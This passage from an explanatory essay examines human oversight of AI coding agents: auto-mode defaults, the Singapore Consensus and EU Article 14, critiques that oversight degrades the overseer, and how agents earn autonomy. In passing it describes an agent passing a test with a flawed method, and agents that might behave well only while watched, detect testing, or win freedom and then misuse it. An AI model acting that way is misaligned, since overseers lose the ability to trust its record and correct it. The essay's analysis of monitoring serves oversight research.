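Salerno and colleagues found a similar mixture in 2026. Of the 107 people who answered their questions about permissions, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, and 40% said they let it run with little active monitoring. The first figure is compatible with the earlier interviews, because a person who isn't watching an agent steadily can still stop it when they happen to see a problem. About 70% pay closer attention when the work is important or risky, and 32% step back after an agent has performed reliably several times.

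A tight deadline can also lead people to give an agent more freedom, even when it has not become more reliable. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver something, read none of the agent's work, and released it once it passed a test.

### Defaults and company rules

Many people never choose a level. A new Claude Code user in late 2026 usually starts in auto mode and has to change a setting to see the prompts that new users saw in February. The developer then largely decides how autonomous the agent is, as Feng and colleagues argue a developer can.

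Anthropic defended the new default by citing its safety data and productivity. Among business customers who had adopted auto mode, its users completed about 25% more sets of code changes. Auto mode may not have caused all of that difference, because the most productive teams may have been the quickest to adopt it. Anthropic also sells the agent's working time, which gives it a commercial reason to prefer long uninterrupted runs. But it sees far more sessions than any customer does, so it is much better placed to learn how often a rare failure occurs.

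Anthropic also argues that people give agents less freedom than the models could handle. It cites an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could do software tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. At that rate, a shop owner who left an agent alone with a migration at the edge of its ability would see it fail about half the time. Newer models can do longer tasks, but the length of task a model can sometimes finish is still a poor guide to how long it can work unchecked.

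Employers set the level for many other users. One of the 17 developers used an agent that another team had configured, and didn't think their own team had chosen the model. Krishna (2026), in *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI*, reports that the share of organizations requiring human review of high-risk AI actions fell from 40% to 25% in six months. The share that let systems take such actions without any human involvement rose from 11% to 26%. The figures come from JumpCloud, which sells IT management software and benefits from concern about declining oversight. The direction matches what individual users do, but the size of the change is uncertain.

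### What the Singapore Consensus and EU law ask for

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al.) has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of the leading AI companies. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles. Under its principle on human oversight, people make decisions at defined points in the work, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default", so operators can relax the approval requirements if an agent proves reliable.

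Under the principle, developers build ways for an agent to pause and ask, and use data on its performance to decide when it needs fewer approvals. Companies that deploy agents choose the combination of approvals, monitoring and review that suits their work. Another principle requires that people can pause, redirect and stop an agent, and reverse its actions, through controls it can't tamper with.

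Bengio and colleagues also describe a framework from Singapore's government that lists four triggers for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior, and limits set by the user. The shop's announcement to customers would fall under at least one of these, but the rule about shared email addresses might not fall under any.

In the EU, Article 14 of the AI Act deals with human oversight of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

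- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions too readily
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The article doesn't generally require a person to approve every action, so it leaves the level of check-ins open. An agent that moves a shop's customer records probably isn't a high-risk system, but the same agent might become part of one if the owner used it to reject job applicants.

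These duties don't apply yet. They would have started on 2 August 2026, but the EU adopted an amending law that postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

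### Who is able to step in

Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, arguing that they add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It wants policymakers to ask whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene, and to leave the form of involvement open. Its later experiment with planted commands strongly supports the first part of this argument.

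Critics doubt that people can effectively monitor agents and intervene. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more material than a person can read, so the person starts approving by habit. As the agent does more of the work, the person also gets less practice and loses track of what is going on. When the agent does need help, the problem is rare and difficult, and the person is out of practice. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 and called it an irony of automation.

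Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If a developer trains a model on users' approvals, and tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, the model will learn to write more of them. Users would then have even less reason to read closely.

Much of their evidence about lost skills is indirect. It comes from older kinds of automation and from chatbot use, including a study that measured brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. It is reasonable to predict from this evidence that people will lose skills by supervising agents, but no one has measured this over years of such work. They present the feedback loop as a possibility too.

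Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, list four things that effective oversight needs: knowledge of what the system can do, a view of what it is doing, control over how it behaves, and timely intervention when it fails. In the systems they observed, builders concentrated on intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work. Users can then become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for a failure they had no realistic way to prevent, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

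In one example, a computational biology laboratory tested agents by having them compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to calculate an average for each fly and then average those across the group. One agent instead used a single fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The researchers found the problem only when they reviewed the agent's steps. A stop button would not have helped, because nothing appeared to be wrong.

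Anthropic could answer that none of this supports mandatory approvals. Mitchell and colleagues agree on this point and recommend reviewing related actions in batches, using automated checks, and saving people's attention for decisions that require judgment. Anthropic could add that its automated check caught far more of the planted commands than the testers did.

The critics can reply that the check looks for dangerous commands, and neither the fruit-fly error nor the merging of a married couple's records was a dangerous command. Somebody still has to find such errors, and the user will probably be held responsible for missing them. The critics can also point out that almost every product has a way to stop the agent, so any company can easily claim that its users can intervene.

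Anthropic has the better argument on whether users should approve every action, but the critics have the better one on intervention, because neither a stop button nor a higher interruption rate is evidence that users catch the mistakes that matter. A regulator could resolve some of this by asking providers to measure whether users catch them, for example by planting errors in realistic work and publishing how many users notice. The critics have not yet shown that their own proposals improve the result. Passi is an author of both critical papers and of the study of 17 developers, so the agreement among the three is less independent than it may look.

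### Earning autonomy

The rule in the Singapore Consensus is sensible for routine, reversible work. If an agent has exported customer records correctly 50 times, the owner gains little by approving the next export. But an agent's good record on routine work is little evidence of how it will act in rare, dangerous situations.

Suppose one job in 200 contains a dangerous situation, such as a backup that looks complete but isn't. The table shows how likely an agent is to have a perfect record if it handles ordinary work flawlessly but fails in some or all of the dangerous situations.

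| Jobs so far | Fails in 30% of dangerous situations | Fails in all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86% | 61% |
| 500 | 47% | 8% |
| 2,000 | 5% | Less than 0.01% |

After 100 perfect jobs, the owner still can't rule out that the agent would fail on every bad backup, because it may not have handled one yet. Few small businesses will ever give an agent 2,000 comparable jobs.

The problem is worse for actions that are both rare and harmful. To meet a 99.9% threshold on its record alone, the agent would need to make about 3,000 of the shop's announcements without an error, which would take 250 years at one a month.

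The record can also be wrong. The fruit-fly analysis would have counted as a success if nobody had looked at the method. In the experiment with Python programs, participants fixed only 39% of the flaws that an automatic check had missed. If an owner detects errors at that rate, two known errors in 100 jobs suggest about five in total. Memory is even less reliable. When Mittal and colleagues asked people to recall an agent's failure without prompting, only 36 of 73 described a specific one. Once participants saw examples, each of the 23 kinds of failure was familiar to at least one of them from experience.

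A record is also evidence only about a particular agent doing a particular kind of work. When the provider replaces the model, or the owner gives the agent access to the mail service, some of the old evidence no longer applies. An agent might also behave well because someone is watching. If it effectively pursues misaligned goals, it could earn more freedom and then misuse it. Bengio and colleagues say that their companion report doesn't address such agents.

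Rehearsals can fill part of the gap. The owner, or more realistically the provider, could test the agent on a copy of a database with a bad backup. An agent that fails in 30% of dangerous situations has only a 3% chance of passing ten such rehearsals. Ten rehearsals are slightly more informative than 2,000 ordinary jobs, which would contain about ten dangerous situations on average. But people can rehearse only the dangers they think of, and some models can detect that they are being tested.

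A safer version of the rule would let the agent earn autonomy separately for each kind of action. The shop's agent could soon copy records without asking. It would need to do well in rehearsals before it could delete records on its own, and it would always ask before emailing all customers, no matter how well it had performed. The owner should also be able to take autonomy away after a failure or a change of model.

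### Keeping the supervisor capable

As an agent earns more autonomy, its supervisor gets less practice, and the few cases that still reach the supervisor tend to be the hardest. How much the lost practice matters depends on the skill. A developer who no longer writes code may get worse at judging it, but the shop's owner deals with customers every day and will still know that Maria and Tom Keller are two people.

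Mitchell and colleagues collected remedies from research on automation and on how people use computers, and added a few of their own. Planting errors is one of the most promising, because it directly tests whether someone is still checking. Anthropic's experiment shows that this can be done safely. But a small test gives only a rough estimate. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could be from about 46% to 88%.

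Planted errors might also make people better reviewers if they learn what they missed. The closest available evidence is that participants in the Python experiment improved after seeing their first results, though some of that improvement may have come from practice.

Another remedy is to have people write down their own answer before they see the agent's, so that the agent's answer doesn't influence theirs. For example, the shop's owner could estimate the number of duplicates at the start. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may like a system less when it makes them rely on it less, so many users would probably turn this feature off if they could.

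Supervisors could keep their skills by regularly doing some of the work without AI. For example, a developer might fix one bug in ten by hand. This takes time the agent was supposed to save, and nobody has established how much practice is enough.

Employers could also measure supervision as it happens. If reviewers spend less and less time on each request while approving just as many, they may have stopped reading, but they may also have become faster. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance. Employees who know that their manager measures reading time can also leave a request open while they do something else.

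Passi and Singh want organizations to take more of the responsibility. They recommend that companies make someone responsible for overseeing an agent only if that person has the time, training, authority and expertise to do it. They also want companies to secure access to the records of any incident and arrange independent reviews. These recommendations draw on fieldwork and existing research rather than a trial, but they at least address the unfairness of blaming a person who could not have prevented the failure.

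In the laboratory, the project's lead researcher drew on experience to check one analysis by plotting the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. These alternate in a walking fly, so if the two lines rise and fall together, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The check takes a few seconds and doesn't require reading logs, but only someone who knows how flies walk would think of it. It would miss an error in which the agent attached every label to the video frame next to the right one, because the plot would still look normal. The shop's equivalent, comparing the totals of store credit, would also miss some errors, such as a customer's phone number being replaced with an old one by the agent.
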